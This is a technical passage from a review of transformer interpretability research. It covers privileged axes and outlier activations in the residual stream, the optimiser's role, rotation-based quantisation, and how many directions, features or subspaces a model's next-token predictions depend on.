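Large values keep appearing in the same coordinates, which we wouldn't expect if the axes were arbitrary. Anthropic studied the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

The researchers also used the kurtosis of each token's vector because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A random direction in a high-dimensional space looks like a list of independent Gaussian numbers rescaled to length 1. If a model stores every feature along a random direction, its residual-stream vector is a weighted sum of such lists, and its kurtosis should be about 3. A higher value means the axes are special. A value of 3 doesn't prove they aren't, because the features themselves could have Gaussian values.

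The kurtosis was far above 3 in the native coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The researchers then tested possible causes:

- **LayerNorm:** They replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector, which treats all axes alike. The model performed equally well, and its activations had similar or even heavier tails.
- **Rounding in the finished model:** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make some axes preferable. The researchers rotated all the trained matrices that read from or write to the stream. The loss changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.
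- **Rounding during training:** They trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for every read and write. Both learned as well as the ordinary model.

The second experiment shows that the rotation symmetry holds in a trained model, although Guda presents privileged axes as an exception to it. Training makes the values along the axes uneven, but a rotated copy of the model still computes the same function.

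Both models trained with rotations had a residual-stream kurtosis of about 3. In the model with one shared rotation, the heavy tails reappeared after rotating the stream back into the axes that the layers' weights use. In the model with a different rotation at every read and write, only small tails remained, especially in early layers. A single layer therefore has little effect, and outliers mostly arise when many layers use the same axes.

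The Adam optimizer was the strongest remaining suspect, though the researchers wrote that they "cannot claim to have conclusively put the blame on Adam".

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. At the first step, this makes all non-zero updates equally large. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), Adam moves them in proportion to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0), and Adam moves along it. Plain gradient descent takes the same path in both cases.

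Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that for a model that multiplies two matrices, Adam, RMSProp and Adafactor depend on the choice of basis, while gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo don't. Singh also tested Adam on a transformer, using rotations inside attention heads rather than rotations of the residual stream. Two copies that initially computed the same function diverged at the first training step. By the end of training, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%.

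Merely reordering the axes or flipping their signs does not change how Adam treats them. With random initialization, this probably makes every residual coordinate equally likely to become an outlier. Coordinate 1415 may have massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, but there is no reason to expect that coordinate to be unusual in a separately trained model.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) ran the experiment that Anthropic left out. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories to the same loss with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in that model, but it doesn't show that changing the optimiser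 is enough to prevent them in larger ones.

### Changing the optimiser and the normalisation

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) developed OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's update in the rotated space and rotates it back. They also tried softmax-1, a version of the attention softmax that lets a head attend to nothing. The table shows some of their results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters.

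| Optimiser | Scale in the normalisation | Attention | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 230.4 |
| Adam | One for the whole vector | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times longer | One for the whole vector | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One for the whole vector | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 |
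| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | One for the whole vector | ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323.0 |

Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers such as Adam the primary cause, and the drop in kurtosis from 140 to 3 supports this. But OrthoAdam with the usual RMSNorm gives a higher kurtosis than Adam. The optimiser is therefore only one of several causes. RMSNorm's separate γ for each coordinate also distinguishes the axes.

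The outliers that remain with ordinary softmax are mostly massive activations. In a longer run with one scale for the whole vector, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at later positions, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 at the first token.

In He, Noci and colleagues' *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (2024), outliers appeared with every type of normalisation tested under AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The model without any learned scales had the highest kurtosis, so γ isn't necessary for outliers either. The researchers then trained 125-million-parameter models with SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated space that adapts during training. Kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1, and perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80. Combining SOAP with a new transformer block that has no standard normalisation layers reduced kurtosis to 1.2. (He and colleagues average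 each coordinate's size over many inputs before calculating kurtosis, so their minimum is 1 and their figures aren't comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.)

The block also works in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, an ordinary model trained with AdamW exceeded a kurtosis of 600, while the model with the new block stayed below 10 and reached about the same loss. Limited resources restricted training at that size to 6 billion tokens.

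Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with a single normalisation scale and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings and the unembedding. They compared 1.4-billion-parameter models after 100 billion tokens of training. The last column shows perplexity after rounding weights and activations to 4 bits.

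| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity with 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
| Muon for all layers, including the embeddings | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| Full method, with Adam for the embeddings | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Switching to Muon for everything except the embeddings lowers excess kurtosis by only 13%. The full method almost eliminates it, and a model trained on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimiser's effect must be separated from the effect of the architecture changes. The models have nearly the same perplexity before rounding, so good predictions at this scale evidently don't require extreme coordinates.

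The evidence on whether Muon reduces outliers is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found slightly fewer outliers with Muon than with Adam after fine-tuning on four benchmarks, while *S2D* (2026) reports large outliers with both. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimisers and found the lowest ratio of largest to median activation with Muon and the highest with Shampoo. By Singh's criterion, neither Muon nor Shampoo depends on the choice of axes, so this property alone doesn't prevent outliers. A higher learning rate increased the ratio with all six optimisers.

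Vlassis and colleagues measured the ratio at the input to the unembedding, where a large value does not necessarily contribute much to any logit.

### Rotation as a compression method

The choice of axes can matter a lot when a model's numbers are rounded to 4 bits, a form of quantisation. In the earlier example, one coordinate of a vector is 60 and the other 4,095 have a root mean square of 1. A simple method divides the range from −60 to 60 into steps of 60/7, or about 8.6, and rounds every value to the nearest step, which turns practically all the ordinary coordinates into zero. After a random rotation, the largest value is typically about 5, so the steps are about 0.7 wide and most of the information survives.

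QuaRot, a method from 2024, applies random rotations of this kind to finished models, and SpinQuant learns which rotations work best. Park and colleagues tested both on an Adam-trained model. Simple 4-bit rounding raised the model's perplexity to 14,476, and GPTQ, a better rounding method, raised it to 3,723. Perplexity was 16.6 with QuaRot and 14.9 with SpinQuant. On their model without outliers, perplexity was 45.9 with simple rounding, 14.4 with QuaRot and 13.7 with SpinQuant.

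The rotation itself can't change the outputs, so the evidence comes from rounding, which does much less damage along the new axes. The native axes are therefore unusual in how large values are distributed across them, but the model can do the same computation without storing those values in single coordinates.

SliceGPT (2024) uses the symmetry to make models smaller. It rotates the stream so that the new axes follow the directions along which activations vary most, then deletes the axes with the least variation. Two later activation-sparsity methods, La RoSA and RoShift, rotate the activations before dropping small entries. If each token's computation relied on a few native coordinates, mixing them first should make the dropped entries more important. But RoShift kept more accuracy than TEAL, which works in the native coordinates, although RoShift's other changes may account for part of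 the improvement.

### When the native axes are still useful

Native coordinates can still be useful despite the symmetry. If training reliably places important information along the axes, we can find it by reading the stored numbers instead of searching all possible directions. Macocco and colleagues found Llama-3-8B's 12 outlier coordinates by their size. In a rotated copy of the model, the same 12 directions would matter just as much, but we couldn't find them by looking for large coordinates.

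The axes may also help during training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that randomly rotating the space of weights made Adam perform worse, and that the damage was greater when the rotation mixed weights from more of the model. Anthropic's rotations caused no such loss, possibly because they mixed only the weights that connect a layer to the residual stream. Adam therefore seems to benefit from the usual weight axes, but this doesn't show that individual residual-stream coordinates have a meaning.

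Most of the evidence for special axes also concerns outliers. In the example with one coordinate at 60, the kurtosis is about 900 even if the other 4,095 values are Gaussian. So a high kurtosis for the whole vector can come from one unusual axis and doesn't imply that the rest are special.

We can test the remaining axes by rotating them among themselves while leaving the outlier dimensions fixed. In Llama-3-8B, this would leave 12 coordinates unchanged and mix the other 4,084. If the native count for those 4,084 is lower than almost all the rotated counts, training has concentrated the prediction along ordinary axes as well. If it falls in the middle of the rotated counts, a short list of ordinary coordinates is no more informative than a list drawn from random axes.

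## Small sets of directions that are not coordinate axes

Even if the coordinate axes have no special role, a model's next-token predictions might depend on only a few dozen directions, each mixing thousands of coordinates. Unlike the number of coordinates, the number of directions needed is the same in a rotated copy of the model. But we have to specify which tokens and texts the predictions cover, because for some choices a few directions are enough in any model.

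### When a few directions are always enough

Any single logit depends on only one direction, the token's row of the unembedding. The difference between the logits of "cup" and "glass" also depends on only one direction, the difference between their rows. Ranking n tokens never takes more than n − 1 directions. For example, Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, asked three models questions such as which month comes four months after May, and compared only the logits of the twelve months. At the final layer, eleven directions are therefore enough to determine the answer to all 144 of their prompts, as they would be in a model with random weights.

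The number of texts also limits how many directions are needed. The final vectors from 100 prompts span at most 100 directions, so keeping only those directions preserves all 100 predictions exactly. A claim that predictions depend on few directions therefore means little unless it covers the whole vocabulary and far more contexts than the model has dimensions.

### Keep-only curves for subspaces

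A subspace contains every vector that we can build from a given set of directions. To run a keep-only test on one at the final layer, we choose k directions at right angles to each other, write them as the columns of a matrix B, and calculate the mean normalised vector ū on the selection sample. We then replace each normalised vector u in the test sample with

$$\hat{u} = \bar{u} + B B^{\top}(u - \bar{u})$$

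This keeps the prompt's contribution along the k directions and sets everything else to its average. σ stays frozen because the change comes after the normalisation. The number of directions needed is the smallest k for which the average KL divergence from the intact model is below a threshold we set in advance.

The controls are the same as for a fixed set of coordinates: random subspaces with as many directions, and disturbances of equal size.

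*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) compared low-rank cuts to the representation with random projections and Gaussian noise that distorted it equally, in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Cutting the representation to 25% of its rank at a bottleneck layer lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 7.17 percentage points, but these controls were often just as harmful. The low-rank cut did more damage than every control in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model, test and rank. Much of the drop may therefore come from the size of the disturbance and have little to do with which directions the cut removed.

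### High variance does not mean high relevance

Many studies use principal component analysis (PCA) to choose the directions along which activations vary most. But a direction's effect on a prediction also depends on how strongly the unembedding responds to it. The next table shows three invented directions.

| Direction | Typical variation between prompts | Change in the lead of "cup" per unit | Typical variation in the lead |
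|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.02 | 30 | 0.6 |

PCA ranks A first, although A hardly affects the lead. Ranking by the unembedding alone puts C first, although C hardly varies. B matters most because it has the largest product of how much it varies and how much it affects the lead. This product is only right for one pair of tokens. If we add the squared changes over the whole vocabulary, most of the total comes from tokens that had no chance of being the next word.

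In earlier layers, a few extreme coordinates can dominate the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) studied 25 models and found that a few principal components explain 90% or 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. This concentration coincides with outlier coordinates, whose values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Simple classifiers could still read a word's grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, from the same layers with high accuracy. That information probably lies mostly in the small remainder of the variance, so counting the components that explain most of the variance can understate how many directions carry information.

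A method that reconstructs the stream can also recover less variance but preserve predictions better. *ReSAE* (2026) compared a new method of reconstructing activations in Pythia-1.4B with the standard one. The new method recovered 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for the standard method. But replacing the activations at several layers with the new method's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better.

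### The unembedding's strong and weak directions

A singular value decomposition splits the unembedding into d directions at right angles, each with a singular value. If the normalised vector moves by 1 along one of these directions, the vector of logits moves by a distance equal to that direction's singular value. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, sorted the directions of three Llama 2 models by singular value and divided them into 20 bands. The 13-billion-parameter model has 5,120 coordinates, so each band contains 256 directions. Cancedda calls the band with the smallest singular values "dark" because it barely affects the logits.

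Cancedda tested whether a model can lose these 256 directions without harm by filtering bands out of its internal vectors on 405 English prompts with 13,268 tokens. When the filter acted on the output of the MLP in layer 3 (counting from 0), the loss stayed high until the filter let the weakest band through. As a control, Cancedda also removed parts of a random basis. Removing only the signals that are weak in both the embedding and the unembedding did more harm than removing random directions, until about layers 20 to 25.

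The weak directions are used for attention sinks. The MLP in layer 3 writes a very long vector at the first position, almost entirely along weak directions. The model keeps this vector until the last few layers, then replaces it with a prediction for the first word of a text.

To check this explanation, Cancedda swapped the weak parts between two texts at the same layer and position. Every text begins with the same start marker, so the swap left the marker's vector intact and disturbed all the others. Restoring the weakest band no longer caused a sharp drop in loss. When Cancedda filtered only the start marker's vector, the sharp drop returned. Much like massive activations, the 256 directions are therefore essential mainly at a position that has no direct effect on the next token.

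After layer 12, Cancedda kept the weakest band and removed the five bands just above it, a quarter of all directions. The average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. The filter keeps 3,840 of 5,120 directions, so this is a keep-only test of a fixed subspace. Still, the 0.27 rise in loss raises perplexity by 31%, and later layers could write to the removed directions again. The test also kept 75% of the stream at one layer, which is far more than 1%.

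The choice of filter matters even more for the text the model generates. Cancedda filtered out 10% of the directions after layer 3 and gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska. The model continued with sensible sentences about the weight of grizzly bears when the filter kept the weakest band of directions, but produced a string of repeated letters and numbers when the filter removed weak directions.

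Xu's experiments, described at the start, suggest that weak directions also matter at the final layer because they account for a large share of the difference between the leading candidates. So a weak effect on the logits, like low variance, is not a good reason to discard a direction.

### Directions that the unembedding ignores

Some directions have almost no direct effect on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop sharply around number 755 of 768. The last dozen or so are close to zero, and they call the corresponding directions an effective null space. Entropy neurons, which adjust the model's confidence through the final normalisation, write almost exclusively to this space. In LLaMA2 7B, they looked at the 40 directions with the smallest singular values, about 1% of the total, and again found a distinct group of neurons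 that write mostly there.

In a keep-only test with σ frozen, these 12 directions would appear unnecessary in GPT-2 Small, but if σ were recomputed, leaving them out would change the model's confidence. Whether to include them on the list therefore depends on whether we want to preserve the top token or the whole distribution.

Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They studied these neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M, whose training data is public. Much of the neurons' effect on the loss passes through a single direction corresponding to token frequency. The more uncertain the model's predictions were, the closer they were to the overall token frequencies, with a correlation of −0.63.

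Several models seem to have this direction. Cancedda notes that the strongest direction of Llama 2's unembedding also follows token frequency closely, and Macocco and colleagues found that outlier coordinates favour common tokens in five of eight models. A single direction can thus matter for almost every prediction. But "cup" and "glass" are both fairly common words, so it would have little effect on which of them the model predicts.

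### How wide the readout has to be

The width d of the residual stream limits which sets of predictions a model can make. A table of the logits of every token in every context has rank at most d. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found that models with fewer than about 1,000 hidden dimensions tend to develop degenerate representations late in training and then perform worse. They attribute this to a readout that is too narrow for the variety of real text.

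This limit also applies to a subspace of a larger model. If we keep only 50 directions of a 4,096-dimensional vector, the logits can vary between contexts in only 50 independent ways, as in a model that is 50 numbers wide. The 50 directions might still preserve the top token in many contexts, but they are unlikely to preserve the full distribution across all kinds of text.

A much lower estimate comes from lenses, the trained corrections that predict the final output from an earlier layer. As mentioned earlier, Lombardo and colleagues cite work in which 3% to 10% of the dimensions were enough for a lens. The formula for their own lenses shows what this percentage refers to. A lens with a restricted correction calculates

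$$\tilde{h} = (I + A^{(k)})\,h + b$$

and passes the result through the normalisation and the unembedding. Only the correction A has k directions. The identity matrix I still passes the complete vector h to the readout, so the percentage limits how much the lens changes the vector and doesn't limit how much of the vector the prediction can use. In early layers this makes less difference, because the unembedding alone can read almost nothing there. In late layers, the identity term may supply most of the prediction.

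The useful directions also change from layer to layer. Lombardo and colleagues compared the main directions of the lenses at neighbouring layers in eight models. The directions changed quickly in roughly the first and last fifth of the layers and more slowly in between. When Haim and McNamee tried to shift the predicted month, altering the vectors of the input words worked best in the first two thirds of the layers, while altering the vector at the last position worked best in the final third. A short list of directions from layer 30 will therefore probably not work at layer 5.

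Haim and McNamee also report that, in late layers, the angles between vectors reflect how similar the predictions are, while the vectors' lengths carry information about the context that does not determine the prediction. At the end of a model with RMSNorm, a vector's length cannot change the top token, because the normalisation removes it.

### Twenty-four directions in Gemma-2-2B

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (ICML 2026), Deng, Jin and colleagues studied layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the residual stream has 2,304 coordinates. They trained a model to reconstruct the stream from a list of sparse features and a component limited to 24 directions. Removing the 24-direction component raised the language model's cross-entropy (its average loss on the next token) 7.5-fold. Removing the first 24 principal components raised it 2.8-fold, although the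 two subspaces are geometrically almost identical.

So about 1% of the directions are necessary at that layer, but the size of the increase in loss suggests that the model broke down. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of about 12.5. If the intact model's loss is 2.5, a 7.5-fold increase takes it to almost 19. That would be much worse than uniform guessing, which is only possible if the damaged model confidently predicts wrong tokens, an effect Li and Janson would call spoofing.

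Deng and colleagues identify the component with the top principal components and outlier dimensions. Outliers could explain why two similar subspaces give such different results. Suppose that the stream has a value of 1,000 along one direction and that we remove a direction 1° away from it. About 17 remains, which might be enough to maintain the attention sink, whereas removing the exact direction would leave nothing. If this explanation is right, setting the component to its mean should do much less damage than removing it, as it did with massive activations.

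The component also appears to carry information about the text. Without it, accuracy at classifying the topic of MMLU questions fell from 98.7% to chance. Removing a constant wouldn't cause that drop unless the removal also disturbed the rest of the vector. The component may therefore contain both a constant that keeps the model working and a compact description of the topic, neither of which would be specific to the next token.

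### Variation around the predicted token

Guda's estimate of fewer than 20 effective dimensions includes the predicted token's own direction and two groups of high-variance directions, D and S, which Guda finds by applying PCA twice. In ten instruction-tuned models, D has about 4 effective dimensions and S about 10.5 on questions with one-word answers, for a total of about 15.

These prompts are variants of only 14 questions, and most of the answers are "yes", "no", "true" or "false". On 96 story openings, the effective dimension of D alone rises to 13.6 on average and to 23.4 in one model. Guda's finding that the number does not increase with the model's width is still informative, because the method allows it to increase. But the prompt sets have at most 224 prompts each, which is too few to show how many directions the model would need for a whole corpus.

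Guda also argues that the predicted token's direction is separate from the directions with the most variance, since the average angle between them is 84° to 87°. But in 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89° from a single axis and about 87° from a subspace with ten axes, so we would expect roughly this angle by chance. At the final layer, the angle falls to 73° on the one-word questions, so the predicted token's direction overlaps with the high-variance directions more than a random direction typically would.

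The interventions provide better evidence. Guda rotated the vector's component within D or S without changing its length, at about 70% of the model's depth and at every generation step.

| Part of the stream rotated | Directions | Text changes at the first token | Response becomes a different kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 64.0% | 42.3% |
| S | 16 | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| The next directions by variance | 33–51 | 23.1% | 6.5% |

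Rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace had less effect than rotating D or S in every model and changed the kind of response in only 1.5% of cases. But a random subspace contains much less of the variation between prompts than D does, so rotating it moves the vector less.

The third row shows that the boundary at 15 or 20 directions is somewhat arbitrary. The 33 to 51 directions just outside it have nearly the same effect as S, so a count that included everything with this effect would be several times larger.

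The rest of the stream also affects predictions. In a separate experiment at about an eighth of the model's depth, Guda shuffled the thousands of remaining directions once and measured the change in the next-token distribution. The KL divergence averaged 2.8, which was 50 to 1,000 times the effect of disturbing D or S. The difference is partly because later layers repaired the damage to D. In the seven dense models, the intervention turned D by about 100°, but D was within 2° of its original orientation by the second-to-last layer. D might therefore hold the model's current answer, while the remaining directions hold the information needed to recompute it.

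In June 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described another small set of directions, a "verbalizable" subspace that they believe mediates between deeper computation and surface predictions. Like Guda's method, theirs builds on reading intermediate vectors with the unembedding, but the methods differ too much to compare the dimensions of the two subspaces directly.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

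A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a residual-stream vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In the notation of *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, it calculates

$$f = \sigma_a(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

where x is the original vector, x̂ its reconstruction and σ_a an activation function that sets most entries of f to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction, usually called a feature or latent. The dictionary contains many more directions than the stream has coordinates. An SAE for Llama 3.1 8B in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) has 65,536 features for 4,096 coordinates.

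*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on ten models, with a dictionary four times the stream's width and 64 features active at each position. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 64 out of 16,384. The 64 features can differ from position to position, so this number is not comparable to the figure of 11 to 90 coordinates. Specifying only which 64 are active takes about 600 bits. Over many texts, the active features can span all 4,096 dimensions, so a small number per position does not imply that the model uses a small subspace.

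The number of active features is also a setting of the SAE. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) lists public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 active features, all trained on the same model. To infer how many features the model needs, we have to check how well each reconstruction works. Inserting the reconstruction into the model is, in effect, a keep-only test, because it discards everything that the active features miss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* calls the resulting increase in loss the splice cost. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, say that the increase was significant even for SAEs trained using the language model's gradients. They reduced it by fine-tuning the language model to fit the SAE, but we can't infer from the adapted model how many features the original one needs.

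Removing individual features is no easier to interpret. When Deng and colleagues ablated the 787 SAE features that align most closely with their 24-direction component, cross-entropy rose only 2.9-fold, compared with 7.5-fold when they ablated the component itself. Ablating 2,048 topic-related features left topic classification almost unchanged. The dictionary apparently stores the same information in many features, so a feature can look unimportant just because others duplicate it.

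### Directions that work only when someone patches them

Researchers can also search for a subspace by optimisation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions so that replacing the values along them with those from another prompt changes the model's answer as intended. Such a search may find a subspace that the model never uses.

Consider two directions in an imaginary model. Along the first, the stream has a value of 1 when the sentence is about a drink and −1 when it is about a letter, but no later layer reads this value. The second is always 0, but a later layer would change the prediction from "cup" to "envelope" if it were −1. The model normally makes its choice through some other route. Now take the direction halfway between the two, v = (1, 1)/√2, and replace the drink sentence's component along v with the letter sentence's:

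$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, -1)$$

The second value is now −1, and the model predicts "envelope". In the unpatched model, v plays no role, because the model never reads one part of v and the other part never varies. The experiment still looks like a success, because v distinguishes the two sentences and patching it changes the answer. Removing v instead would also be misleading, because it would set the second value to −½.

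Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this effect in 2023 as an interpretability illusion and found examples in a name-completion task and in factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even desirable explanations can count as illusions under the 2023 paper's definition. They also argued that the paper's practical examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the subspaces. The dispute is partly about the word "illusion", and the arithmetic above is valid either way, so a successful patch isn't enough to show that the model normally uses a direction.

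We can test for the effect by splitting the direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they read. In the example, patching only the first value gives (−1, 0), which later layers treat like (1, 0), and patching only the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both sentences. If neither part has an effect alone but their combination does, the direction is suspect. The split is easy at the final layer, where we can use the unembedding's singular values to find the directions it ignores. At earlier layers, different attention heads and MLPs read different directions, so there may be no part that all of them ignore.

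A compact subspace also need not correspond to a few SAE features. *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces* tried to rebuild subspaces that DAS found in Gemma and Qwen models from a small number of SAE features. Success depended strongly on the geometry of the SAE's dictionary, including how closely its best-matching features aligned with the subspace. Two measures of that geometry explained 89% of the variation in cases left out of the fit. The number of features needed to rebuild a subspace therefore depends partly on which SAE is used.

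### Readable but unused

A classifier trained on the residual stream, called a probe, can find directions that predict something about the text but that the model may not use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested this in small two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets, such as "([{}])". Predicting the right closing bracket requires identifying the most recent bracket that is still open. The model could also track how many brackets are open (the depth) and how far apart two brackets are in the nesting.

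Probes of the residual stream could recover both the depth and the distance. But removing the depth directions caused no loss of accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and removing a few distance directions caused almost none. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension as the distance subspace caused substantial losses. Blocking the second layer's attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking its attention to a random earlier position lowered it by 1.4 points.

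Random directions mattered more than directions with a known meaning because they overlapped more with the directions that hold the answer. The streams in these models have at most 64 coordinates, so removing a random set of 16 directions removes, on average, at least a quarter of the squared length along any other direction. The probe's directions can have almost no overlap with those that hold the answer. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, removing 16 random directions would remove only 0.4% on average. Removing random directions therefore disturbs a large model much less, so having a larger effect than this control is less impressive there.

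Changing the depth and distance directions in the queries and keys, which determine where attention goes, showed that these directions do help the model find the matching bracket. Attention has probably already used the information by the time the model makes its prediction. Sharma and colleagues saw the same contrast between readable directions and attention in a small model trained to match verbs with their subjects. They caution that both tasks depend on retrieving a single token, and that they did not test larger models.

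### What the different numbers count

The next table compares the estimates.

| What the number counts | Number of directions | How researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Directions kept after layer 12 of Llama 2 13B, from Cancedda | 3,840 of 5,120 | Keep-only test, with 31% higher perplexity |
| Directions that GPT-2 Small's unembedding doesn't ignore, from Stolfo and colleagues | about 756 of 768 | Singular values, no ablation |
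| Directions in a lens's correction, cited by Lombardo and colleagues | 3% to 10% of the width | Accuracy of a trained lens that still receives the whole vector |
| Compact component in Gemma-2-2B, from Deng and colleagues | 24 of 2,304 | Removal test |
| Variation near the predicted token, from Guda | about 15 | Participation ratio on one-word questions |
| Active features per position in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B | 64 of 16,384 | Chosen by the researchers |

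These methods all show that a small fixed set of directions can be necessary in the middle of a model. The result of 24 directions in Gemma-2-2B is consistent with Grant and Wang's finding that removing 20 directions left Mistral-7B unable to complete any factual statements. None of the small numbers in the table comes from a test that kept only those directions and discarded the rest of the stream. The only estimate from such a test is in the thousands.

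That estimate is probably too high, because Cancedda chose the directions by their strength in the unembedding rather than searching for the smallest subspace that would work. GPT-2 Small makes all its predictions from 768 numbers, so several hundred directions are enough for a model of that quality. Larger models make better predictions, and a keep-only curve could directly measure how much of that improvement would remain if their final vectors were limited to 768 directions.
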